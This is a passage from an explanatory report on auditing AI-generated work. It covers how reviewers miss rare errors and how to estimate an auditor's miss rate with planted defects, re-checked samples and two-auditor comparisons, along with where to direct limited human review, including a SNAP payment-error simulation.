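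In Lijo's model, even a worker whose beliefs are exactly right misses a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, so a higher miss rate doesn't prove that people are making a mistake. With the numbers in the earlier example, that worker misses 8.5% of the errors when one draft in ten has an error, and 85% when one draft in a hundred does. The same number of errors escape in both cases, and more checking would not be worth the time. The low-prevalence effect is harmful when a miss is serious enough that the extra search would have been worthwhile, as with cancer.

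The mammography study implies that an audit reviewer who finds 90% of the errors in a test where half the items are defective may find far fewer in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, even if they are equally hard to see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes this effect as stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding cases with known targets, to make targets seem less rare, helped no more than having two people screen every case.

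### Does it help to see the machine's findings first?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer, similar to how an AI auditor attaches comments to lines of code. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that in earlier experiments CAD improved detection when its marks were correct and worsened it when they were wrong. A mark in the wrong place can draw attention away from a cancer elsewhere.

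Kunar tested whether it matters when people see the software's marks. In one experiment, some participants saw the marks at once, while others saw them only after searching the image. Those who searched first missed fewer targets overall and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, participants could choose whether to use the software, and few did. These were visual-search experiments, so they can't establish how many more cancers a screening clinic would find by delaying the marks.

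Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a similar comparison on code. They had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems. The developers started some reviews from scratch and others with a review by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4. For the rest, they got a review that correctly identified every planted problem and that the researchers presented as automatically generated.

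The developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT raised. They concentrated on the lines its review pointed to, whereas developers who started without a review commented on a much wider range of places in the code. Those with ChatGPT's review found more minor problems than those without help, but no more serious ones. They didn't save time, even when the review they received was perfect, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

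The developers did check the AI's comments, and seeing a review first didn't make them more confident in their own, so this isn't simple complacency. But they neglected the rest of the program. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) quotes a user of an automatic reviewer who worried colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". That was only one survey response, but it describes how a list of findings can give false assurance about everything not on it.

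Other studies found people making more effort when AI was involved:

- *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people who reviewed short Python files. Some saw a label saying that an AI tool had written certain passages, and others saw the same passages without it. Reviewers examined the labelled code just as closely and spent more time on it.
- *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people.
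- *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials in which reviews took longer when more AI-written fixes were on display, because engineers felt responsible for checking those too. Hiding the fixes from reviewers by default removed the slowdown.

These results don't contradict the evidence on over-trust. A label that says "an AI wrote this" may make people suspicious, while a clean audit report or a long record of good work gives them a reason to check less. None of the three studies tested that kind of reassurance.

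AI assistance has also improved checking. Contractors who worked with OpenAI's CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. Kong and colleagues cite a randomised study of 22,467 peer reviews for the ICLR 2025 conference, in which an AI commented on reviews people had written. Reviewers updated their reviews 26.6% of the time, and the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases, presumably meaning 89% of the updated reviews. Acceptance rates stayed the same. As in Kunar's better condition, reviewers made their own assessment before they saw the machine's.

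Developers may resist that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers in a trial at WirelessCar Sweden generally preferred to get the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that they might lose little time by waiting. But no study described here has tested both orders on code with a current model. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) still lists automation bias among the effects of AI-written changes that need controlled and field studies.

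### Fewer comments on more code

Outside experiments, the clearest sign of reduced checking comes from open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues collected data on pull requests in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. For pull requests that a person had reviewed, they counted the reviewers' comments on specific lines.

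In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 such comments per 1,000 changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for the others. Among pull requests without detected AI use, the share that got any human review stayed at about 80%, so tracking only this share would not have revealed the drop in comments.

AI-marked pull requests were less likely to get a review, typically by 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests by the end of the study and commented on specific lines in 3% to 7%.

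Bodkin and colleagues call the falling comment rate "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right, though other explanations are possible. The line counts include generated files that nobody would normally read. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, and an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious ones. The AI label is also unreliable because many tools leave no trace, so some of the "other" pull requests contain AI-written code. The rate fell for both groups, and the data don't show whether reviewers trusted the code or had no time to read it.

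Naito's argument concerns the second group. When reviewers keep getting more work than they can check at the required depth, they either skip some items or check each one less thoroughly, and approval becomes nominal. This can happen even if they don't trust the work more than they should. Patent offices provide some evidence. When examiners get a promotion that reduces the hours allotted to each application, they search less for prior art and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

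A decline in the detection rate can be hard to notice. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 items a month, 10% of which contain an error, and find 60% of the errors. They catch 60 and miss 40. If the volume doubles and reviewers rush, finding only 30% of the errors, they still catch 60 a month but now miss 140. A manager who counts only the errors caught would conclude that review is working as well as before.

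Naito limits this hypothesis to fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical check can settle whether it is correct. A software company's situation is less bleak because it can tell its own staff to submit less code and can automate some of the checking.

### Testing whether anyone understood the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing reviewers' understanding directly with a *comprehension audit*. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it at a meeting called at short notice. The participants can use tools to navigate the code but can't have an AI answer the questions. If nobody can explain an important part, the organisation pauses any release that depends on it until someone can.

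One of the paper's fictional examples shows what this could add. A team has built a program that runs many experiments and promotes the best result. Every pull request has been reviewed and all the tests pass. The team lead explains the overall design well and says that the program excludes experiments that stop early. A colleague opens the code and finds that it instead fills in their missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished experiment could win. An audit of the paperwork would have missed this, because all the approvals were in place.

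Selective audits can detect a widespread problem without examining everything. If the people responsible would fail on 25% of contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The prospect of an audit might also make people read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

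Nobody has yet piloted comprehension audits, and the paper estimates that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. The audits also test a team's understanding of its work rather than the work's correctness. Under the proposed rules, a team that understood its work thoroughly but was wrong would still pass, with a recommendation to improve its methods.

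## How can an audit's misses be measured?

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 reports, and people confirm that 30 of its flags are real defects. The audit log has the same 30 confirmed defects whether the auditor missed 5 others or 500, because missed defects aren't logged. The detection rate is 30 divided by the total number of defects, which can't be found from the log.

A good log can at least distinguish work that the auditor passed from work that it never read. In 16 of the runs behind *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon's 2026 study of AI code review, every reviewer in a round failed and left an empty list of findings, just as perfect code would. The log marked these runs "UNREVIEWED, not clean". Kwon overlooked this label at first and wrongly concluded that the system had deleted findings without a record.

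A team needs evidence from outside the audit to estimate how many defects an auditor missed in the work it read. The team can plant defects, wait for missed defects to show up later, re-check a sample of passed work, or compare two auditors. Each method biases the estimate in a different way.

### Planted defects

A team can insert 50 errors into sound reports, mix them in with the usual work, and count how many of the errors the auditor flags. If it flags 35, its detection rate on planted errors is 70%. This method is quick, and the team knows where every planted error is. But the planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones the generator makes.

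Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, claim that tests with planted defects overstate how well models detect defects by an order of magnitude. They had five models review 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the changes with planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

The study doesn't support such a large gap. The median planted change was 5 lines long, and the median real one was 117. Nearly all the changes under 50 lines were planted and all the longer ones were real, so the effect of planting can't be separated from the effect of length. The real items were also pull requests that fixed bugs, and a program marked the lines each fix changed as the bug's location. The paper doesn't mention reversing the fixes first. If the models saw the pull requests unreversed, they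 were reviewing repaired code and often had nothing to find. On another benchmark of 50 real pull requests, where people had written the expected comments, the same model scored 0.364. The paper also reports that two models together found a smaller share of bugs than one of them alone, which is impossible if every finding from either model counts.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports a much cleaner comparison in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. For each of 42 designs, 12 AI reviewers checked one version with a real mistake by an AI code generator and another in which a program had changed a single operator. They missed the real mistake in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). A team that used the planted bugs to estimate its miss rate would therefore expect 18 misses per 1,000 defects and get 56. Mahmud suggests that the real mistakes are harder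 to spot because the code around them was written to look right, while a changed operator stands out.

Planted errors in text can stand out too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test of AI peer reviewers where a model inserted contradictions into papers. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a judge scored 0.939 on constructed errors and 0.827 on physician-curated errors.

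Planted defects can also understate detection. McAleese and colleagues also studied bugs that contractors had spotted in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than these and more severe on average. The difference in difficulty makes sense, because a person had already caught every bug in the second set. Whether planted defects overstate detection therefore depends on who plants them and which real defects they stand in for.

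A perfect score may only mean that the test was too easy. Kwon tested the model that scored the reviews by adding 206 false claims about the code to its input, at three intended levels of difficulty. The scorer rejected all of them at every level, so how it would handle harder claims is still unknown. A team can make its planted defects more realistic by copying mistakes its own generator has made.

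### Is the answer key right?

A test with planted defects also needs sound items to measure false alarms. Items of either kind can be mislabeled.

Mahmud started with 120 pairs of correct and buggy designs and found that six of the "buggy" ones worked exactly like their correct versions and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of all the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) reports that a model was supposed to write convincing false answers, but a length setting cut some of them to a few words without warning. If a program instead makes each false answer by applying a fixed rule to a correct one, another program can compare the two and confirm the change.

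In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) used a similar safeguard for 31 defects planted in 25 pull requests. Each defect had its own test, and Wynter confirmed that the test detected the defect in the altered code but not in the original.

The scoring should also check that the auditor flagged the item for the right reason. In Mahmud's study, the models named the actual defect in 94% of the 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained the defect in only 41%. It also rejected many correct designs, so some of its detections were probably luck.

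Supposedly clean items need the same scrutiny. Most of the flags that Dong's auditor raised on results packages meant to be clean identified faults that Dong had introduced by accident. If Dong had not committed in advance to reading every flag on a clean item, the false-positive rate would have partly measured those mistakes. Whether an item is clean also depends on the standard. In the clinical study, the share of notes with something reportable rose from 27.8% to 96.5% when the standard changed, so a note that is clean under a lenient standard may need a flag under a strict one.

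Rereading only the flagged items makes the auditor look better than it is. If a flag on a supposedly clean item turns out to be right, the false-positive rate falls, but if the auditor misses a fault in such an item, nobody rereads it and the detection rate doesn't change. The team should therefore also reread some of the supposedly clean items that the auditor passed.

### Defects that come to light later

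Instead of planting defects, a team can count the missed defects that users later report. Suppose an audit finds 70 real defects in a quarter's work and users report another 10 over the next three months. The detection rate appears to be 70/80, or 88%. If user reports reach 30 after two years, the rate falls to 70/100, or 70%. The estimate can only fall as more missed defects surface, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the detection rate.

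This limit is fairly useful for failures that people notice, such as a crash or a payment to the wrong account. For a wrong figure in a report that nobody reopens, the limit may stay too high forever. Defects also surface sooner in heavily used work, so a drop in reports can mean only that fewer people are using the product.

Tracing failures back to the work that caused them loses many more cases. After tracing the bugs and filtering out those that seemed impossible to catch in review, Pereira and colleagues kept only 584 of the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench, about a quarter. The filter may have excluded bugs that a good human reviewer would have caught.

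A reviewer may also find different kinds of bugs from the ones that get fixed. *PROBE* (2026) reports this difference between the bugs coding agents find and those software maintainers fix. An agent could then score badly against a list of later fixes while finding real bugs that nobody has reported.

### Re-checking a sample of passed work

Someone competent can measure an audit's misses without waiting for errors to surface, by re-checking a random sample of the work that passed. Lijo defines escaped defects by a blind audit of this kind, done after the work is finished. In a re-check, "blind" should mean that the reviewer doesn't know the first verdict, since people may search less carefully if they know an item has passed. Mixing in some flagged items helps hide that verdict.

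In the earlier example, an auditor flagged 30 of 100 defective reports and passed 826 reports, 70 of them defective. The team doesn't know how many defective reports passed, so it re-checks 200 of the 826 and finds that 17, or 8.5%, are defective. At that rate, there would be about 70 misses among all 826, and the detection rate would be 30/(30 + 70), or 30%. Because of sampling error, the number of misses could be anywhere from about 42 to 98, which puts the detection rate between 23% and 41%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is based on the mistakes the generator made in the team's own work.

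A sample with no defects still leaves room for some in the rest. If a share p of the passed items is defective, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

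p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 100 clean re-checks, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of passed items are defective. Lijo uses the exact version to work out when a worker could safely stop checking an AI's drafts. In Lijo's example, checking is no longer worthwhile if the error rate is below 0.85%, and the worker would have to check 352 drafts without finding a defect to show that the rate is that low. One defect among them would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.3%.

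The rule of three assumes that the items are a random sample with independent errors. In one part of Kwon's study, the scorer found no false claims among 178. The rule would put the error rate below about 2%, but Kwon declines to call this an upper limit because the claims came from repeated reviews of the same eight files.

It also assumes that the re-check finds every defect. If it finds only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). With s at 50%, 352 clean re-checks support a limit of 1.7%, and getting back to 0.85% takes about 700 clean re-checks. If the re-check can't detect a certain type of error at all, clean results set no limit on the rate of that type, however many there are.

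Re-checking with the same AI auditor is a poor choice. In Dong's main study, the eighth reading caught only about 2.7% of the defects that the first seven had missed. At that rate (s = 2.7%), 352 clean re-checks show only that the defect rate is below about 32%.

A second model's agreement is weak evidence for the same reason. In Kwon's study, another model re-judged 40 of the scorer's decisions and agreed with all 40. By the rule of three, the two could still disagree on up to about 7% of such decisions, and both could be wrong on some decisions they agree on. Kwon also gave the scorer 12 real claims altered to be false, and it rejected all 12. This is better evidence because the right answers were known, but with only 12 claims, the scorer could still be missing up to about a quarter of such errors. The team can test a human re-checker the same way, by including a few items with known defects.

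### Comparing two auditors

Two auditors who work separately can provide an estimate of the number of missed errors without an answer key. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose auditor A finds 30 real defects, auditor B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B is equally likely to find a defect whether or not A found it, then B's 24 should also be about 40% of all the defects, which gives an estimated total of 24/0.4 = 60. In general, the estimated total is A's count times B's count, divided by the number of defects both found.

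| | 12 shared | 18 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 30 | 30 |
| Found by B | 24 | 24 |
| Found by at least one | 42 | 36 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 40 |
| Estimated missed by both | 18 | 4 |

If the auditors share a blind spot, they can miss far more than the 4 defects estimated from an overlap of 18. Suppose the work has 60 defects, 20 of which are of a type that neither auditor can detect. A finds 75% of the other 40 and B finds 60%, independently, so A finds 30, B finds 24, and they share 18. The formula still gives a total of 40 because the 20 undetectable defects affect none of the three counts. The auditors have actually missed 24 defects, and A's detection rate is 50%, not the 75% that the comparison suggests.

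The estimate will also be too low if some defects are harder, but not impossible, for both auditors to find, because both will tend to find the same easy ones. AI auditors tend to make the same errors, as an earlier section described, so an estimate from two of them is better read as a minimum.

Auditors with different strengths can cause the opposite bias. Dong's data tables allow a check of the formula, because Dong knew that 140 of them were faulty. The validator flagged 92 and the AI auditor 65, with 45 in common. The formula gives 92 × 65/45, or about 133 faulty tables, which implies that both missed 21. The true number was 28. The estimate is fairly close partly by luck, because two biases partly offset each other. Both auditors missed every table with shuffled target values, which lowers the estimate, while only the validator caught duplicated rows, which raises it.

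The formula also needs accurate counts. Before applying it, someone has to remove the false alarms and decide when two findings describe the same defect. If 3 of the 12 shared defects go unrecognised because the auditors worded them differently, the overlap falls to 9 and the estimated total rises from 60 to 80. Even with perfect matching and independent auditors, chance would typically move an estimate of 60 by about 8 in either direction.

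### Three runs on one case

Teams often get more data from a small set of planted defects by running the auditor on each one several times. Kwon's experiment shows how misleading this can be. Kwon planted defects in eight files and had four review systems examine each file three times, which gave 24 runs per system. Three systems were versions of Kwon's own pipeline, in which two AI models review the code. One version made a single pass. In the other two, each model then revised its list of findings in a second pass. The models saw each other's lists in one of these versions but not in the other. The fourth system was an outside tool called octo.

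A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Runs that found the defect, of 24 | p if all runs are independent | p with runs grouped by file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, list hidden, against one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
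| Two passes, list shown, against octo | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| Two passes, list shown, against one pass | 18 and 14 | 0.359 | 0.500 |
| Two passes, list hidden, against list shown | 22 and 18 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

Repeated runs on the same file mostly gave the same answer. Four systems each examined eight files, and in 21 of the 32 combinations of system and file, the system found the defect either every time or never. The second and third runs therefore added little information, so the two significant results Kwon could have published from the third column are weaker evidence than they appear.

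In the first comparison, the two-pass version did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If the two versions were equally good, each of the five differences would be equally likely to favor either one, so the chance of all five favoring the same version, which is the grouped figure, would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

The results don't show that a second pass is useless. With eight files, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. Kwon estimates that detecting smaller ones would take 12 to 25 files, and more runs on the same eight wouldn't help. The second pass also added only two runs to the gap between 22 and 14. The rest came from the first pass, which found the defect in 20 runs in one version and 14 in the other, even though the stored prompts were identical.

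The comparison with octo has another problem, because 7 of octo's 24 runs produced no findings. Kwon also built the test files and knew the results when revising parts of the scoring, so someone else should repeat the experiment with more files.

Wynter grouped runs in the same way when testing whether coding agents repaired planted defects. Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone, succeeded in 26% of 125 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 19% to 34%. But they covered only 25 pull requests, five times each, and grouping them widens the interval to between 11% and 41%. In one comparison with another model, grouping raised the p-value from 0.029 to 0.27.

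Large effects can remain statistically significant after grouping. When Haiku received defect locations from an external checker, its repair rate rose to 69%, with a grouped p-value below 0.001. Wynter's company sells that checker, so an independent repeat would be useful here too. Mahmud's comparison of real and planted bugs also has a p-value below 0.001, but that calculation, unlike Wynter's, treats 504 pairs of verdicts as independent although they cover only 42 designs. The difference went in the same direction for 10 of the 12 reviewers, but they all reviewed the same designs.

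### Findings that the audit discards

Some misses are defects that the auditor found but a filter, such as Cloudflare's coordinator, then threw away. Teams usually calculate precision from the findings that remain. Suppose an auditor makes 100 findings, 60 of them real:

| | Findings kept | Real ones kept | Precision | Real ones discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 |
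| Moderate filter | 50 | 45 | 90% | 15 |
| Strict filter | 20 | 19 | 95% | 41 |

The strict filter has the best precision but discards more than two thirds of the real findings. If a report gave only precision, this filter would look like the best of the three. Kwon saw this trade-off when an earlier version of the pipeline kept only findings on which models from different companies agreed. The error rate fell, but the number of useful findings also fell, from 8 to 6. Kwon treats this as an anecdote because it happened once.

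A team can count discarded findings if the system saves them, unlike defects the auditor never noticed. The team can then re-check a random sample of the discards. In the example with the moderate filter, about 6 of every 20 would be real. The team can also test the filter with planted defects, by counting how many are on the list before and after filtering. In Kwon's final experiment, the last verification step removed two to four claims from each version's results, none of them planted defects.

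Kwon's pipeline doesn't mark a run as complete until it has reviewed its discards. Kwon contrasts this with a production code-review tool whose instructions warn that removing a correct comment "silently destroys a real finding" and tell the filter to keep a comment when in doubt. But the tool deletes rejected comments without saving a list or a count, so its users can't find out how many real findings they have lost.

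## Where should human attention go?

An audit often leaves people with more to check than they have time for. In the running example of 1,000 reports, the auditor flags 174 and passes 826. A team with time for 100 reviews could read flagged reports, sample the ones that passed, start with the reports that could do the most harm, or read the reports the auditor was unsure about.

### One hundred reviews on 1,000 reports

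Of the 174 flagged reports, 30 (17%) are defective, compared with 70 (8.5%) of the 826 that passed. The table shows the average result if the team picks 100 reports at random from one group or the other, assuming the reviewer recognises every defect and never raises a false alarm.

| | 100 flagged reports | 100 passed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 17.2 | 8.5 |
| Defects left in unread flagged reports | 12.8 | 30 |
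| Defects left in unread passed reports | 70 | 61.5 |
| Typical 95% range for the number of real flags (actually 30) | 22 to 38 | No estimate |
| Typical 95% range for the number of misses (actually 70) | No estimate | 28 to 112 |

Reading the flags finds twice as many defects but gives no information about the 826 reports that passed. Sampling those reports shows that the auditor misses many defects, though not exactly how many. The team can't calculate a detection rate from this sample alone, because nobody has checked which flags are correct.

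This auditor's flags aren't very helpful, since 100 reports picked at random from the whole batch would contain 10 defects anyway. If the auditor had a detection rate of 90% and the same false-positive rate, reviewers would find about 38 defects in 100 flagged reports and one or two in 100 passed reports, so reviewing flagged reports would be the obvious choice. But the team can't tell which kind of auditor it has until someone reads some of the reports that passed.

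The comparison also assumes that every review takes equally long. If a flag points to a line and checking it takes half as long as a full review, the team can check all 174 flags in the same time and find all 30 real ones. But the reviewer may then neglect the rest of the report, as developers in Tufano and colleagues' study neglected the rest of the code.

### Reading by possible harm

The value of reviewing a report is roughly the chance that it has a defect multiplied by the harm the defect would do. In this example, a flagged report is about twice as likely to be defective as one that passed. A passed report therefore deserves review before a flagged one if a defect in it would do more than about twice as much harm.

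Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reports go to a regulator, where a defect takes 20 hours to sort out, and a defect in any other report takes one hour. Reviewing a passed report for the regulator saves 8.5% × 20, or 1.7 hours on average, while reviewing an ordinary flagged report saves about 0.17 hours, or ten minutes. The team should therefore read all 50 of the regulator's reports first, whether or not the auditor flagged them. Reviewing an ordinary flagged report uses more time than it saves if the review takes longer than about ten minutes (the same reasoning as in Lijo's break-even error rate).

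This approach can catch types of error that the auditor never detects, because the choice of reports doesn't depend on the auditor. But it requires a reasonable estimate of the harm an error in each report could cause. If the team never reads the low-harm reports, it also won't notice when small errors in them become common enough to matter.

### Error review in the US food-benefit programme

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the US buy food, has unusually good data on what its errors cost. A state's *payment error rate* is the total of its overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of the benefits it issues. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of benefit costs from October 2027. States can reduce their rate by having experienced staff check cases before paying benefits, but they don't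 have enough staff to check every case.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways to use these staff. The data come from the programme's quality control, in which state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases and interview the households again. The records give the size, location and cause of each error, so the simulation can estimate how many dollars in payment errors a review scheme would remove.

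- In *risk-based review*, a statistical model trained on records from 2022 and 2023 ranks the 2024 cases by their probability of an error. Reviewers then search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and the search has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.
- In *AI-only review*, an AI system flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. Reviewers check only the flags, at 5 minutes each, and correct 80% of the real errors flagged.
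- In *combined review*, reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases. They then search the cases without flags in order of risk.

Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI's flags from the recorded errors, without having an AI system read any case files, and assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be real errors.

Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 started with an error rate of 6% or higher. AI-only review could bring 19 of these below 6%, risk-based review 25 and combined review 26. In California, AI-only review brought the rate below 6% quickly, while risk-based review needed about 10 times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, AI-only review ran out of errors it could detect while the rate was still above 6%.

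The result for AI-only review depends heavily on which errors the AI can see:

| Errors visible to the AI | Below 6% with AI-only review | Below 6% with combined review |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mistakes in applying policy, entering data and calculating | 14 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Main assumption: also incomplete information and failures to verify or follow up | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Broad: also information that applicants withheld, misstated or didn't report | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

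The broad assumption is optimistic because documents rarely reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. The AI would need information from somewhere else.

How reliably the AI flags the errors it can see matters less. Under the main assumption about visible errors, AI-only review reaches the target in 17 jurisdictions if the AI flags 60% of them and in 21 if it flags all of them. A state considering such a tool should therefore first ask how much of its error comes from information missing from the case files. Combined review depends less on this share because people also search unflagged cases.

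In combined review, nobody searches the unflagged parts of flagged cases, so errors there can go undetected. This is one reason the District of Columbia narrowly misses the target. An alternative that searches those parts too, and follows the risk ranking throughout, brings all 27 jurisdictions below 6% but usually costs more.

In the jurisdictions where both methods reach the target, risk-based review typically takes about seven times as much reviewer time as combined review. Part of combined review's advantage comes from assuming that flags are quicker to check and easier to correct. If checking a flag takes 10 minutes instead of 5, the ratio falls to 4.2, and if an ordinary search succeeds 80% of the time, it falls to 2.8. Combined review is still faster in both cases, but only a trial on real case files can show whether an AI system would flag errors this well.

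Two other features make the simulation optimistic. Chohlas-Wood used hindsight to select the best set of case parts to search, and the public records give lower error rates than the official ones, which makes the target easier to reach. Even so, the estimated cost of review was generally far below the smallest penalty a state would face. A state whose reviews cost less than its penalties should consider hiring more reviewers as well as deciding how to use the ones it has.

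### When the next checks belong in unflagged work

An audit of AI-labelled job advertisements shows how reading only the flags can misdirect attention. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid than comparable on-site ones. The difference was about 9% with the model's labels and about 15% after the audit corrected them.

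Checking only the postings labelled remote wouldn't have revealed the problem, because about 95% of those labels were right according to the text. But the model had missed 55% of the postings that employers marked as remote. It tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and these were often for better-paid jobs. Counting them as on-site narrowed the pay gap by lowering pay in the remote group and raising it in the on-site group.

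Farahat tested this by correcting one type of error at a time, using the employers' markings as the truth. Removing the false positives left the estimated gap at about 8%, while removing the misses raised it to about 17%, close to the 16% given by the employers' markings. About two thirds of the bias came from which remote jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed.

A team wouldn't know this before its audit, so Farahat recommends a pilot that reads some flagged and some unflagged records. In the LinkedIn pilot of 350 postings, misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias (90% interval 58% to 99%), so the advice was to check unflagged postings next. Farahat then added a rule that labelled a posting remote if its location was just "United States". The rule recovered many of the misses and reduced the share of the bias due to misses to about half, so the advice changed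 to checking both groups. A team may therefore need to reallocate its human reviews after improving the auditor.

The pilot also has to be large enough to show which type of error matters more. In synthetic data where misses caused only 12% of the bias, a pilot of 400 records turned up four misses, which wasn't enough to tell. The results from a pilot of 1,500 correctly pointed to the flagged records for the next checks.

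The 91% comes from one dataset and one model, and it measures bias in an average pay gap. A team that wants to repair as many individual records as possible may need a different allocation. Farahat divides the later checks by *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group a share proportional to its size multiplied by how much its audit results vary. For the 1,000 reports, the best split for estimating the total number of defects would be about 22 flagged reports and 78 passed ones. Those 100 reviews would find about 10 defects, compared with 17 from reviewing only flagged reports.

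If a pilot finds no errors in a group, the formula would give that group no further checks, so Farahat sets the group's error rate to the upper limit from the rule of three instead of zero.

### Letting an AI judge pass on hard cases

A team can also let the auditor decide the cases it is sure about and send the rest to people. This requires a measure of uncertainty and a threshold above which the auditor *abstains*, or gives no verdict. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a method for setting the threshold when an AI judge chooses the better of two answers.

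The judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the method averages the two probabilities that answer A is better. If the judge gives A a 95% chance both times, the average is 95% and its uncertainty is low. If it gives A 90% in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 60%, and the judge is probably reacting to the order. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average p,

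−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which is 0.20 at 95%, 0.67 at 60% and at most 0.69, when p is 50%.

To set the threshold, the team needs a *calibration set* of cases that people have already judged. If the team wants at most a share α of the accepted verdicts to be wrong, SCOPE picks the highest threshold at which

(wrong verdicts accepted + 1) / (all verdicts accepted) ≤ α

With α at 10%, it could accept 100 calibration verdicts if no more than 9 were wrong, because it counts one extra error in case the next verdict is wrong. Badshah and colleagues prove that the error rate among accepted verdicts will then be at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets, if the calibration cases and new cases are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that the new cases are like further random draws from the same source.

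In tests on three benchmarks with a target error rate of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong on average. The share of cases the judge could decide varied much more, from 98% for the strongest combination of judge and benchmark to 25% for the weakest, which would have left the other 75% to people.

Some abstention is unavoidable if a judge's overall error rate μ is above the target. Even if it abstains only on cases it would get wrong, a share a of all cases, the error rate among the rest is (μ − a)/(1 − a). Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses the resulting minimum,

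a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

to check whether a target is realistic. The weakest judge in the SCOPE tests was wrong on about 26% of cases, so it had to abstain on at least 18%. It actually abstained on 75%, because its uncertainty score did not separate right from wrong verdicts well enough.

When the judges in the SCOPE tests stated their confidence as a number, those numbers were no better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. The entropy score did better, but it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. The judges were older models, and newer ones may be better at stating their confidence.

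The team should set a separate, stricter error target for passes, because a low error rate among all accepted verdicts isn't enough for an audit. If 10% of reports are defective, an auditor that confidently passes every report meets a 10% target without finding any defects. In the example of 1,000 reports, 8.5% of the passes are wrong. To reduce this to 2%, people would have to take over at least 55 of the 826 passed reports, and probably many more, since the auditor will be confident about some of its misses.

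### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

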